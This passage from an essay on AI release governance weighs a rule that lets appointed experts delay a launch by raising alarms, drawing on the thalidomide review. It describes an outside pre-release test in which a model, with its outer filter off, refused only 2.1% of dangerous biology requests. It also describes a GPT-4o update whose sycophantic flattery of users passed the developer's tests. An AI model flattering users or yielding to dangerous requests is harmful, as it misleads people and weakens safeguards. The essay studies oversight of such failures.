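The American review of thalidomide shows the value of delay. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative, which was already on sale in Europe, in the United States. By law, the application would take effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer in charge, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, and later became worried about reports of nerve damage. In late 1961, while the application was still pending, doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew it a few months later. More than 10,000 children worldwide had been born with such defects.

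The delay Kelsey caused was valuable even though her early objections were not about birth defects, the worst danger. A tester who finds a model's tone slightly off could likewise prompt a useful delay without identifying the most serious problem. But people remember Kelsey's case, like that of the GPT-4o testers, because the reviewer was right. Delays have also kept useful drugs from patients, and one success is weak evidence of how often a reviewer's doubts prove justified.

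The testing of GPT-6.2 Astra is a less dramatic example, but the timing is more clearly recorded. SecureBio, an outside group, tested the model's safeguards against dangerous biological requests and described the work in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio received early access on 26 October 2026 and reported a weakness four days later. With the outer layer of protection switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of the requests in one test, whereas earlier models had refused all of them.

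OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused every request. SecureBio received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report a week later, and the public release followed on 17 November. The outer protection had blocked all these requests throughout, so the weakness mattered mainly if someone found a way around that protection. Still, a small outside group found a fault and got it fixed within a testing period of about three weeks. Its measurable result was hard to dispute, unlike the vague unease of the GPT-4o testers.

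### Obstruction

A limit on the number of alarms does not limit how much damage each one does. A rival could wait to raise an alarm until the day before a launch, when a delay is most expensive. If that timing raised the cost of a check from 5 to 20, a warning would need at least a 20% chance of being right to justify the check, and many honest warnings would no longer qualify.

The developer can reduce this burden by accepting alarms during its normal testing period, when a check can run alongside other work. After that, it could require stronger evidence. It would have to exempt faults that nobody could have found earlier, such as those introduced by a last-minute change to the system.

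One check can also cover several alarms about the same release. If twenty dishonest experts all claim that a model gives dangerous medical advice, one investigation can answer them for 5 units instead of 100. But they could each report a different fault. A developer could then investigate the most serious claims first and limit the total delay, but this would let attackers crowd out an honest warning, so the limit on each person's alarms is still necessary.

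### Who counts as an expert

Whoever chooses the experts may have more influence than the experts who can raise an alarm. A developer that picks its own experts can choose people who rarely object, and employees may hesitate to delay a product that their managers want to release. In the example with 20 experts, at least one notices a serious fault 88% of the time. If the developer chose 15 people who would never speak up, at least one of the other five would notice the fault only 41% of the time.

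If an outside body chooses the experts, the opposite danger is that a rival company or campaign group might get its own people onto the list. Several separate bodies could instead each appoint a few experts, with a limit on the total number of alarms each body's appointees may raise. Anyone who took control of one body would then control only a small share of the alarms, and a developer that did so could not silence the experts appointed by the others.

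A fixed list will also leave out people whose knowledge nobody expected to need. The ten specialists in a rare disease would probably not be on a general list of AI safety experts. One solution is to let a verified expert use an alarm on behalf of someone outside the list. A doctor who found a dangerous answer would then have to convince only one person on the list that it deserved a check, rather than outvote everyone who liked the answer. The experiments with written complaints suggest that a specific description of the fault would make this much easier.

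### Checks that settle nothing

The calculation has so far assumed that a check always finds a real fault. If it finds one only with probability *d*, the warning needs a higher chance of being right:

*p* > *c* / (*d* × *H*).

If a check finds 40% of real faults (*d* = 0.4), the minimum chance of being right that a warning needs to justify the check rises from 5% to 12.5%, so a warning with a 10% chance is no longer enough. If the developer just repeats tests the system has already passed, *d* may be close to zero.

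This would have been a serious difficulty in April 2025. The GPT-4o update had passed OpenAI's tests, but none of them measured sycophancy, and the testers hadn't named sycophancy as the problem. A useful check would have had to start by finding out what was bothering the testers. More people could have held long conversations with the old and new versions, without knowing which was which, and then compared notes, as the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study did. If they had noticed the flattery, OpenAI could have built a test for it, as it did for the failures it saw in 2026.

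Some checks will end without a clear answer, so the rule must specify in advance what happens next. If the developer has to hold the system back until someone proves it safe, a few experts can use a check to block any system whose safety is hard to prove. If the developer can always go ahead, experts have little protection against faults that are hard to test for.

The same arithmetic can help a developer choose between releasing the system and investigating further. Suppose a warning has a 10% chance of being right, and a check that finds 40% of real faults finds nothing. The chance of a fault falls only to about 6%. A longer investigation would show for certain whether the fault exists, but would cost the equivalent of 20 units of harm. If the fault would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm is about 6, and the developer should release the system, perhaps to a small number of users first.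 The developer should wait for the longer investigation if the fault would do 1,000 units of harm, because the expected harm is then about 60.
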